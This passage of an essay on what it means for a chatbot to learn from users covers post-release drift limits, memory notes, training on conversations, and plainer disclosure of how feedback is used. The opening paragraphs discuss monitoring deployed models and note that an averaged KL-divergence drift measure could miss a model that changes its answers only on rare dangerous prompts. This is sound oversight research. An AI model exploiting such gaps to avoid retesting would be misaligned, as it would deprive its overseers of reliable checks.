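The Oxford initiative suggests limiting how far a released model may move from its tested state and automatically retesting it if it exceeds that limit. It also suggests logging what the model has learned, separating the parts that store safe behaviour from the parts that learn, and replacing one-off approval with continuous monitoring. It is most hopeful about tools for inspecting a model's internals. If researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features that make a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check after every update that these were still intact. Such tools are not ready, and checking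 the weights this way would miss a change in behaviour caused by a note.

A limit on drift could cover both cases if it measured behaviour. One candidate measure is the KL divergence between the tested system's answers and the current system's. In the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, this quantity predicted fairly well how much a language model had forgotten. But it is an average, so if one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous, a model could change its answers to all the dangerous prompts and barely move it. Testers would have to measure drift on dangerous prompts separately, with realistic notes in the system's memory.

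A test report should at least state whether the weights can change after the test, whether the memory was on, and what was in it. Readers also need to know how long such changes can last, whether one user's feedback can affect other people, and whether the developer has kept the tested version to go back to.

### What "it learns from you" suggests to a user

A person who hears that a chatbot "learns from you" could reasonably expect it to remember tomorrow that they prefer kilometres, to get better at the kind of work they give it, or to pass on what they taught it to other people. Passing it on would be welcome if they had corrected a wrong distance, but not if they had shared a business secret. A stored note is enough for the chatbot to remember a preference, and sometimes enough for it to get better at the work. Passing on what one person taught it usually requires training on the conversation,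 or notes that several users share.

Saying that a model doesn't learn from its users can also mislead. The Oxford initiative writes that today's models learn nothing from their conversations with users and that every interaction starts fresh, but it also mentions ChatGPT recalling a user's name. These statements are consistent if only changes to the weights count as learning. But someone who has told a chatbot about an illness may take "it doesn't learn from you" to mean that the subject will never come up again, and then see the chatbot mention it in a later chat about holidays.

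Storing notes and training on conversations are separate processes, so stopping one may not stop the other. After the user deletes the note about the illness, the original conversation may still be in the company's logs, and the company may train on it if its terms and the user's settings allow this. Refusing permission for training does not necessarily switch off the memory. Once a company has trained a model on a conversation, deleting the conversation does not change the model.

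Rating buttons can cause a similar misunderstanding. A user who presses thumbs-down may feel that they have reprimanded this chatbot, when at most they have helped a little to train a later version, as with GPT-4o. Finding out how many users misunderstand these things would take surveys, not an analysis of the word "learning."

A company could avoid most of the confusion by stating four facts about each way in which its product uses feedback:

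| Use of feedback | What changes | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correction in a chat | The context | Until the chat ends or the text drops out of the context | That user | Yes, by starting a new chat |
| A stored note | Text outside the model | Until someone deletes or rewrites it | That user, or everyone who shares the notes | Yes, except for what the system has already done with it |
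| Training a later version | The weights of a successor | As long as that version, or one built on it, is in use | Everyone who uses it | Only by retraining or returning to older weights |
| Frequent updates to shared weights | The weights of the model in use | Until later updates reverse it | Everyone who uses the model | Yes, by restoring an earlier copy, which also removes what other users taught it |

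For the stored note, the company might write, "This assistant saves notes about you and uses them only in your own chats until you delete them." A user can check whether this is true, which they can't do with "it learns from you".
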